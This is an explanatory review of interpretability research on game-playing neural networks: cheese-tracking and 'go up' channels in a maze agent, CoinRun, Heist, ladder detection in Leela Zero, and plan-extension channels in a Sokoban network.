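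When the cheese is outside that block, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner instead. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start the same and then split at a *decision square*. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the agent on 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the block. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It was less likely to reach it when the cheese was far from the corner or from the decision square.

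### Channels that track the cheese

The layer that Mini and colleagues studied is about halfway through the network and has 128 channels of 16×16 activations. An earlier blog post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), explains how they chose their channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then looked through the channels whose activations changed. Channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it. Zeroing this channel slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's tendency to seek cheese, with no other visible effect. The team found ten more channels that tracked the cheese by inspecting the rest of the layer.

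The researchers tested these 11 "cheese channels" by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

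The result was less clear when averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese locations matched and by 1.26% when they were random. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Even with the cheese in the same place, swapping the cheese channels had more effect than swapping the others. The researchers suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. Averaging over all squares can also hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

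The researchers then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure reliability, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route. The average in 13×13 mazes was 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it only to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways to locate cheese.

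These are probabilities per move, not success rates. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-move route without a mistake 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. It probably reaches the target more often than that, because it can still arrive after a detour. The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner, and the mouse was more likely to reach those squares even without an edit. However, editing seven of the channels raised the score at every distance from that route.

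Two channels with the same apparent role can have different effects. According to the blog post, editing channel 88 worked much like editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seemed to affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Integrated Gradients indicated that later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently, although both track the cheese.

The researchers also took the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese, which they called the *cheese vector*. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. One of their hypotheses is that the network already detects the cheese well enough, so a stronger signal changes nothing. If so, this is an example of the saturation that gradients can miss.

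### Channel 121 and the way up

Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, studied the last convolutional layer of the same network. The layer's activations pass through a ReLU and then two fully connected layers that choose the action. To find channels that help choose a direction, Betley made two mazes that differed by a single wall. The path to the cheese led up in the first maze and right in the second. Channel 121's activations summed to 36.7 in the first and 1.9 in the second.

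Betley then rotated the pair to produce eight mazes, with each direction correct in two of them. The sum was 35.3 in the other maze where up was correct, and at most 10.4 in the remaining six. The sum ignores where the activations occur, but Betley found no spatial pattern except that high values occurred only near the mouse.

The next test used random 25×25 mazes, 1,000 with the cheese in the training block and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. In both sets, high sums were associated with the cheese being up. The association was much more reliable in the first set, where a sum above 30 meant that the way to the cheese almost certainly led up.

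Betley then placed the mouse on decision squares where the sum was above 30 and recorded its most likely move. Channel 73, which is most active when the way to the cheese leads right, gave such similar results that Betley checked three times for a mistake. In the table, "that way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73. The figures are percentages of mazes.

| Channel | Location of the cheese | Cheese that way, mouse goes that way | Corner that way, mouse goes that way | Cheese that way, mouse does not go | Corner that way, mouse does not go |
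|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | Training block | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121 | Elsewhere | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 | Training block | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 | Elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

When the cheese was in the training block, high activity in channel 121 nearly always meant that going up led to the cheese. The corner lies in a different direction at a decision square, so the channel was tracking the cheese in these mazes, not the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity more often meant that going up led to the corner. The mouse still went up in 95% of those mazes, which usually took it away from the cheese.

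Betley cautions that decision squares in the first set are closer on average to both the cheese and the corner, which may explain part of the difference. In the second set, the channel was less likely to indicate the way to the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner.

These figures alone don't establish that channel 121 moves the mouse, because other channels could have been pushing it up at the same squares. There is some sign that other channels matter. When the cheese was outside the training block, the mouse went up in 99% of the cases where up led to the corner but only 89% of those where up led to the cheese, even though channel 121 was above 30 in both.

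### Why removing the channel helped

To test for a causal effect, Betley put the cheese in the bottom right corner, where the mouse rarely needs to go up. He then compared the original network with a copy whose channel 121 was always zero. The test used 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares, because the mouse very rarely finds cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze. Zeroing the channel raised the success rate from 40% to 52%.

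The altered network succeeded where the original failed in 15.7% of mazes, and the reverse happened in 3.5%. Both succeeded in 36.6% and both failed in 42.2%, so the published figures add up to only 98%. Random variation between runs would produce gains and losses about equally often. There were more than four gains for every loss across so many mazes that the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

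Betley concludes that high values in channel 121 make the mouse go up, and that this is usually harmful in these mazes. That is the most natural explanation, but the test measured success, not logits. Zeroing the channel could have helped in another way, for example by making the mouse's moves more random and therefore less likely to take it to the top right. A more direct test would measure how zeroing the channel changes the margin of "up" over the other actions. Researchers could also raise the channel's activations at squares where they are normally low and see whether the mouse goes up.

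If Betley is right, the channel's effect matches the label "go up", and the harm comes from the situations in which it activates. A label such as "the way to the cheese is up" would fit the training mazes but fail elsewhere, because it describes those situations, and they change when the cheese moves. The later layers respond to the channel as they did in training, when going up while it was active almost always led to the cheese. Removing the channel might therefore reduce success in the training mazes, although Betley does not report that test.

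The post also offers a guess about why the channel responds to the corner. The network may have first learned to head for the top right, then gradually learned to look for cheese. Training stopped once it reached the cheese every time, which may have been too soon to remove what it had learned earlier.

### Mixed directions and the 16-channel test

Betley labelled eight other channels by comparing their sums on the eight rotated mazes. Some channels are labelled with a single direction, such as 71 (up), 17 (down) and 123 (down), and others with two. Channel 21 had sums of 22.8 to 34.5 in the four mazes where the correct move was down or left, and at most 0.8 in the rest. Channel 7 is associated with up or right, and channel 35 with up or left. Betley used random mazes to check only the labels for channels 121 and 73, so the other labels are more tentative.

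Mixed channels can still specify a direction together. If channels 7 and 35 are both active, up is the only direction they share. But someone who had seen channel 7 only in mazes where up was correct might label it "up", and then be surprised when its activity pushed the mouse right.

In another test, Betley zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important for distinguishing the original two mazes. This changed the action probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. Betley takes this as a sign that many channels share the relevant information. Cancellation could also partly explain the result. The ten labelled channels cover all four directions, and if the 16 channels were similarly mixed, zeroing them would have removed opposing pushes.

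Betley had doubts about this test because it replaces the channels' values with zero. Zero is a reasonable choice for channels 121 and 21, which are often close to zero in normal use. But channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it gives the later layers a value they never normally receive. This makes the 16-channel result hard to interpret, but it is a much smaller problem for the result on channel 121.

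The clear labels may also depend on how the game builds its mazes. If we number the rows and columns from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always corridors and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. On any other corridor square, the mouse can move only vertically or only horizontally. Betley suggests that a network trained on less regular mazes might not have a channel with such a clear "go up" role.

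### Signed contributions in CoinRun

Three years earlier, another team had measured signed contributions in an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player jumps over enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent's network outputs a logit for each action and a value estimate, which is roughly the probability that the agent will reach the coin. The researchers divided this estimate among the channels of the third of five convolutional layers. They used the version of Integrated Gradients that follows a straight line through the hidden activations, starting from zero.

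To summarise the results, they looked for groups of channels that tended to contribute together, treating positive and negative contributions separately. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel. Many responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. As expected, the groups that responded to coins usually raised the value estimate, and those that responded to enemies usually lowered it.

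There were exceptions, such as a scene in which the channel group for buzzsaws raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers' best guess was that correlations in the game had left the signs of these effects partly undetermined. For example, suppose a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, and the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both rules give the same total when the two appear together, so training would do little to favor either.

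If a network used the second rule, its wall channel would lower the estimate of success, even though long walls appear when success is near. Removing the channel would make the estimate 1 point too high at the end of every level. Unlike the inhibition in a banana detector, this negative effect doesn't rule out a lookalike. To find out which rule the network had learned, researchers would need to show it a wall without a coin.

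The team also tested the labels by editing the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the buzzsaw signal. The agent then failed because of buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. But when the team made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited network must therefore still have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

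In CoinRun, a channel can also have its expected effect at the wrong time. The network once misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw, and its value estimate fell from 94% to 85%. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but most of the effect came from the player's position. This resembles the failure of channel 121, although the CoinRun error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

### An agent with several goals

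*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock. The student trained a five-layer convolutional network, modelled on the CoinRun network, to play the maze game Heist. The agent must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key in that order to open locks, and then reach a gem.

The student found no separate channels for different targets in the later convolutional layers. When the student put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all of them, but with different average activations for each. As the agent moved along the corridor, the averages for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

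This suggested that changing the overall level of activation might change the agent's target. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Normally, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer sent it to the green key in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%, the highest rate for that key in this layer. In the second layer, adding only 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75% of trials.

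The agent could still navigate the maze after most of these changes, but the student found it hard to predict which offset would lead to which object. The results also complicate the use of ablation in this network, because a replacement value that changes the average activation could act as a signal to pursue a different target.

The student thinks negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still needs to visit. As the agent collected each object, the negative activations around it rose towards zero. In one game, the average activation of channel 18 in the fourth layer rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive offset would make the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. The student is less certain why a negative offset leads the agent to the red key.

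To test this explanation, the student set the activations in chosen parts of the maze to zero. The agent always avoided those parts and went to an unaltered arm, even when the student moved the objects. Altering 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time, and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

The thesis summary describes negative activations both as marking places to visit and as suppressing future goals. The result fits the first description better. If negative activations inhibited movement or suppressed the goals in those places, removing them should have attracted the agent, which is the opposite of what happened.

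However, the test may not have isolated the effect of the negative activations, because it also removed positive activations in the same places. If a ReLU follows each convolutional layer, as in the CoinRun network, and the student altered the values before the ReLU, replacing negative values with zero would change nothing in later layers. The agent's response would then have to come from the positive activations. Altering the negative and positive values separately would show which ones matter. In the cheese-seeking agent, replacing channel 55's negative activations with a smooth background made little difference to steering.

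The student also trained sparse autoencoders on the third and fourth layers, with four times as many features as channels. The agent performed about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, but individual features could still redirect it to several objects, depending on the feature's activation. The student concludes that the shared channels aren't an artefact of polysemanticity. This is plausible, but the test is not very demanding. If the objects differ mainly in how strongly they activate the same direction, an autoencoder needs only one feature, active at different strengths, to represent them. Most of the successful redirections also required activations above the 99.9th percentile of their normal range.

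The first layer did have specialised channels. Five channels each detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five detected red keys and three detected the gem. The network therefore started with separate signals and combined them in later layers.

### How far results from one network extend

Each of these studies examined one trained network in depth. One network is enough to prove that something is possible, such as a channel whose removal helps an agent succeed. Interventions can also establish what a channel does in that network on the inputs tested. But studying one network can't establish how common such channels are, or whether the same training would produce them again.

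The mouse's behaviour recurs in other networks. Mini and colleagues examined 13 networks trained with cheese in top right blocks ranging from 3×3 to 15×15. In all of them, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found a bias towards the top right corner in a network trained on mazes, along with features for walls and paths. Networks can share a bias without using similar channels to produce it, so these results support the findings about behaviour more than those about channels 55 and 121.

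Other preferences may be less consistent. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze game to investigate why agents tend to prefer colour when they must choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels, that this choice was arbitrary, and that the preference could change because the training task did not determine it. Someone who studied only one of these agents could easily mistake its preference for a general rule.

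The number of training levels also affects whether channels have clear roles. When the CoinRun team trained agents on 100,000 levels, two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the features they examined to be interpretable. With 100 levels, they judged 4% to 53% to be interpretable. The researchers considered these figures only illustrative because the judgements were subjective and they could sometimes guess which agent they were examining. In the Heist study, the roles of individual channels drifted during training, although the broader pattern of negative activations persisted.

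Steering through internal representations may not work as well in other kinds of network. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to redirect a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers tried to find and change the agent's representations of its intermediate goals, but had little success. Retraining a small number of the network's weights worked better.

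Researchers could test Betley's explanation on the maze networks trained on different block sizes. Channel numbers are arbitrary, so they would need to repeat the paired-maze search for a "go up" channel in each network. If training with the cheese close to the corner causes the problem, these channels should indicate the way to distant cheese more reliably in networks trained on larger blocks, and zeroing them should help less when the cheese is in the bottom right corner.

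## Channels in networks that play Go and Sokoban

In the maze agent, one channel on its own seems to push the mouse up. Researchers have also found interpretable channels in networks that play two harder games, Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In these networks, a channel's effect depends so much on other channels that the researchers had to explain channels in groups.

### Ladders in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19×19 points, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture on every move, and the defender can only postpone it by adding one more stone to the group. The stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if the staircase first reaches another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender gains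 a turn and escapes. Whether a ladder is worth starting can therefore depend on a single distant stone.

Ladders are difficult for Go programs, and some are given information about them as input. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, has four input channels about ladders, including one that marks every point where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) therefore studies Leela Zero, which receives only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. The network has 40 residual blocks, numbered from 0, with 256 channels each. Its policy head gives a logit for each of the 361 points and one for passing, and its value head predicts the winner. In games, a search program uses both to look ahead, but Du studied the network alone.

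Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder, and added a breaker to one board in each pair. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (calculated from the mean log probabilities). Du used only two starting lengths for the ladders because the network performed much worse on shorter and longer ones.

### Why a channel keeps its meaning

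Each block computes a change f(x), adds it to its input x and applies a ReLU. If a block adds nothing to a channel, the channel's values pass through unchanged. Later blocks can refine the information in a channel instead of copying it to another one. The network could still move information between channels, but residual connections make it easy to keep information in place.

The ReLU after each addition prevents an exact sum over blocks, as we saw earlier. Du handles this by crediting each block with the change that actually occurred:

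$$\tilde f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + f(x)) - x.$$

The block's output is then exactly x + f̃(x), and f̃ equals f wherever the ReLU does nothing.

To test whether channels keep their meaning, Du applied the policy head to the output of every block, as in the logit lens. The shape of the board was recognisable even after block 0. On two example boards, the best moves stood out after block 10, but the full output did not closely resemble the final policy until after block 30. Some channels track each player's stones through the whole network. Others change roles partway, which is easy because a block can reset a channel to zero by adding a large negative number before the ReLU. So a label found at one depth usually applies to nearby blocks, but not always to the whole network.

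### How the two heads read the channels

The policy head first combines the 256 channels into two grids. A linear layer then mostly copies each value in these grids to the logit for the matching point, so the weights that form the grids show which channels raise the logits for moves. Channel 166 has the largest positive weight on one grid and channel 24 on the other. Channels with positive weights highlight good moves and those with negative weights mark illegal ones, so both kinds have the effect their apparent role suggests.

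The pass move has no point on the board. One of the two grids is shifted down by a row, which leaves its top row free, and the logit for passing comes mainly from that row. The other grid also contributes a little, especially through its third row from the bottom, so a channel that recommends a move in that row should also make passing more likely.

Du tested this prediction with a board whose best moves lay in that row and three rotated copies of that board. On the original board, the network gave passing two to three times the probability it did on the rotated copies. Rotating a Go board doesn't change the game, so the extra probability can't reflect a better reason to pass. It looks like interference, in which a recommendation to play at one point slightly raises the logit for passing. But the evidence for individual channels is indirect, because Du changed the board and not the channels.

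The value head combines the channels into a single grid. The points where activity raises the estimate of the current player's chances form a checkerboard, and the points where activity lowers it form a second checkerboard, offset by one column. A channel's effect on the estimate could therefore reverse if its activity moved by one column. Du could not explain the checkerboards, because this network has neither of the usual causes, pooling and filters that skip positions.

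### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study the language model GPT-2 small. Like resampling ablation, path patching replaces a component's output with that component's output on another input, but only along chosen routes through the network. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output.

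They illustrate it with a network of two residual blocks, f₀ and f₁. If we write the network out in full and give each path its own copy of the input, the output is

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. Changing only x₁ affects the path through f₀ and then straight to the output, while changing only x₃ affects the path through both blocks. For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ multiplies its input by −0.5, the original input is 2 and the replacement is 0.

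| Path from f₀ that we patch | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| Directly to the output | −1 | −4 |
| Through f₁ | 5 | +2 |
| Both | 1 | −2 |

Patching f₀ everywhere gives only the net change of −2. Path patching separates this change into a direct effect and an opposing effect through the later block. The two effects sum to the net change here because both blocks are linear, but they may not in a real network.

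Leela Zero's 40 blocks create more than a trillion such paths, so Du patched large groups of them. Activations from the board with a breaker replaced those from the board without one, and Du measured the result as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}},$$

where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network treated the board as if it had a breaker.

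### One channel in the first five blocks

Blocks before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, but when Du included indirect paths, roughly the first five blocks had a very large effect. Du then patched individual channels in blocks 0 to 4. Channel 118 alone had an effect of 79.9%, and the next largest effect was 15.7%, from channel 244. Based on the average figures above, the effect of channel 118 would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%, and that of channel 244 would lower it to about 27%. Direct logit attribution would have missed channel 118, because the channel affects the output almost entirely through later blocks.

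The signal forms about as early as it can. Each block has two consecutive 3×3 filters, so information travels at most two points per block. On one example board, the breaker needed at least four blocks to affect the ladder move, and channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards by block 4.

Channel 118 seems to indicate a possible ladder breaker whether or not there is a ladder, so it is wrong to call it a ladder channel. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's recommended moves changed completely, but channel 118 looked nearly the same. Other channels must supply the information that a ladder has started, and later blocks must combine it with the information from channel 118.

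Du concluded that the network uses simple heuristics for ladders. Du found other channels whose activity resembled the ladder being played out across the board, which would have suggested that the network looks ahead, but these channels had no causal effect on the ladder move.

How channel 118 forms is less clear. Du identified 154 block and channel combinations that matter for it, spanning 89 channels. Together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%, about 40% of the effect of patching channel 118. The rest of the network is also involved. In a test that patched each channel at every block, 152 of the 256 channels had effects of at least 1%.

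These results come from simple ladders that all run from upper right to lower left. Two other researchers on the project found a similar early channel for each of the other directions. Ladders from real games may be harder. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) collected about 1.7 million of them and trained a new output to predict whether the defender would escape, while keeping the rest of each Go network fixed. Its results agreed with earlier findings that programs trained in this way struggle to recognise ladders fully.

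### Late blocks with the opposite effect

Du reports no single channel whose effect on the ladder move runs against its apparent role. But some whole blocks near the end of the network do something similar. When there is no breaker, they make the network less confident in the ladder move. Du suggests they may keep the network from being overconfident, but leaves open whether this is right.

The idea comes from Wang and colleagues, who found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name in sentences about two people. They guessed that this hedges against mistakes that would incur a high loss. With two possible answers and the logarithmic loss described earlier, reducing confidence from 99.9% to 99% raises the loss by 0.009 when the model is right but lowers it by 2.3 when the model is wrong. Hedging therefore reduces the average loss if such predictions are wrong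 more than about 0.4% of the time.

This could explain why training would produce opposing components, but neither study tested it. One could test it directly by removing the opposing blocks and checking whether the network's probabilities become too extreme across many positions. If they don't, the blocks may instead be erasing earlier outputs, as some attention heads do in the language model that Janiak and colleagues studied.

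### Plans stored by direction in Sokoban

A Sokoban player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels. Each level has 10×10 squares and four boxes. The network has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, runs them three times before every move, and keeps its activations from one move to the next.

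The 2024 study found that simple classifiers, called probes, could predict from the activations which way each box would go. Changing the activations to alter these predictions also changed the agent's moves. But the study could not find several plans represented at the same time, or anything to decide between them. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled the channels, read the weights between them, and found both. They published a revised version as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026).

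Researchers inspected all 96 channels of a Sokoban network by hand and identified 59 as *path channels*, which store planned moves by direction. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the plan is to push a box right from that square. Of these 59 channels, 20 represent box moves, 10 represent agent moves, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, 16 mark objects or the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

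Two boxes may need to pass through the same square in different directions, so the network keeps separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and the long-term channels cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. For example, the plan might be to push one box right from a square and later push another down from the same square. Until the first push, an active short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel stores the later move. After the push, the suppression stops and the later move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

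"Active" does not always mean positive here. Channel 17 of the middle layer represents downward pushes with negative activations, and several other path channels do the same. The signs of weights need similar care, because each activation h is a product of quantities called gates. Leaving out memory terms that matter less, it is approximately

$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j),$$

where μ is a constant, i and o range from −1 to 1, and j ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose μ is 0, and negative activity in the "box down" channel passes through positive weights to give i = −0.8 and o = −0.7. If j = 0.9, the result is +0.43. A channel with negative activity and positive weights can therefore increase the activation of the channel it feeds, as this one does for a channel that represents the agent moving down.

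### Extending a plan and pruning it

A filter's weights from one channel to another form a small grid, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a kernel. Plans begin at the boxes and targets. When the "box right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right. A backward kernel extends the path leftwards from a target. Other kernels add a turn by passing the activity to the channel for a different direction. Paths stop extending at obstacles, and a plan is complete when the path from a box meets the path from a target.

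The same kernels can undo a plan. When a planned path runs into a wall, the wall creates negative activation in the channels that represent the path (or positive activation, if those channels represent moves with negative values). The kernels carry this activation back along the path one square at a time, weakening each planned move. In one 20×20 level, the path from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. The plan first followed the straight branch because the kernels for straight paths have larger weights, but that branch later ran into a wall. The negative activation then spread back to the junction, and the other branch grew until it met the path from the box.

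When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this on 512 levels, in cases where a planned move next to a negative value had lost more than half its activation in a single step. Making the neighbouring value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. This is good evidence for pruning in the long-term channels. In the short-term channels, negative values also come from competition between directions and from rules of thumb that avoid unsolvable positions. The researchers expect that excluding those cases would raise the short-term figure, but they did not report testing this.

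The project began with a simpler example, a small network described in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. In this network, negative values spread from the dead ends of a maze. A junction becomes negative if all the values reaching it are negative, and positive if any of them is positive.

### How one direction wins

The short-term channels for different directions compete at each square. On average, each direction has a weight of about 0.5 on itself and −0.2 on the others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Several channels and gates act for each direction at once, so a single pair of these weights understates the effect. The example below therefore makes both weights five times larger:

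$$\text{down}' = 2.5 \times \text{down} - \text{right}, \qquad \text{right}' = 2.5 \times \text{right} - \text{down}.$$

Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1, as a simple substitute for the network's smooth limits. Suppose a box can reach its target by going down first or right first, and "down" starts slightly ahead.

| Round | Down | Right | Down, without subtraction | Right, without subtraction |
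|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the subtraction, one direction's small lead becomes a complete win in three rounds. Without it, both directions reach the maximum and the plan remains undecided. The same thing happened in the network itself. On a level with two equally good paths, it normally settled on one, but when the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both paths stayed active.

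In this example, the "right" channel supports going right and opposes going down. If down is the correct move, removing "right" at the start would help the "down" channel win sooner, even though "right" represents a good alternative. By round 3, the activation of "right" is zero, so an attribution at that point with a zero baseline would give it no contribution. In a network that runs the same layers repeatedly, we have to specify when we measure a contribution and against what baseline.

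Channel 21 of the last layer represents moves to the right that the agent will make much later, yet it reduces the activity of the channel that signals a move to the right soon. The researchers explain that this removes distant squares from the signal for the next move. This is plausible, because planning to move right much later doesn't give the agent a reason to do so on its next move, but the explanation comes from an informal list of channel descriptions and was not tested separately.

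A winning channel doesn't necessarily represent the shortest path either. The network usually finds short paths because they connect first. When the researchers gave it two partly built paths that were each two squares from the target, it completed the 13-move path instead of the 7-move one. The longer path was approaching the target in a straight line, so it arrived with higher activation.

### How well the channels control behaviour

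To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed channel activations at 10,000 steps of play and measured how often this made the agent switch to an action they had chosen. They compared the results with those of the earlier probes.

| What they changed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Next action, signalled across the whole grid | 99.7 |
| Next action, signalled at the agent's square | 98.9 |
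| Box and agent path channels | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5 |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7 |

The high scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because the final layers compute the action from them. The path channels are a better test of the planning explanation. The agent's path channels probably score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was. The probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which may be why changing the labelled channels worked better.

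In another test, the researchers removed what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps by replacing their activations with ones the network computed from the previous position alone, starting with an empty memory. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. The larger number of path channels could explain part of that gap, but replacing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%. Path channels therefore hold most of the stored plan, though the other channels matter too.

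### From single channels to groups

A readable channel makes it easier to study how a network works, but most of the explanation is in the channel's connections. In the Go network, channel 118 is a bottleneck with many channels before and after it. In the Sokoban network, each direction has several channels, partly because a 3×3 filter moves information only one square at a time. The plan can spread several squares before each move because different layers hold copies of it.

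The Sokoban explanation goes further because it identifies the weights that extend, prune and select plans. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the patterns in these weights by averaging kernels over groups of channels. Most individual kernels between "box down" channels did not show the ideal pattern. The explanation therefore describes what the channels do together better than what any one connection does. It also doesn't account for some behaviour, such as how the network switches between boxes and why moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its plan.

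The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting points. All of them had path channels and extension kernels, and most had competition between directions. In the original network, the signs of the competing weights settled within the first 1% of training. The five networks provide much stronger evidence of a general result than the single maze agent does, although they all have the same design and play the same game. Du studied one trained Go network and suggested looking at smaller versions and earlier stages of its training, which could show whether a channel like 118 appears whenever a network learns to read ladders.
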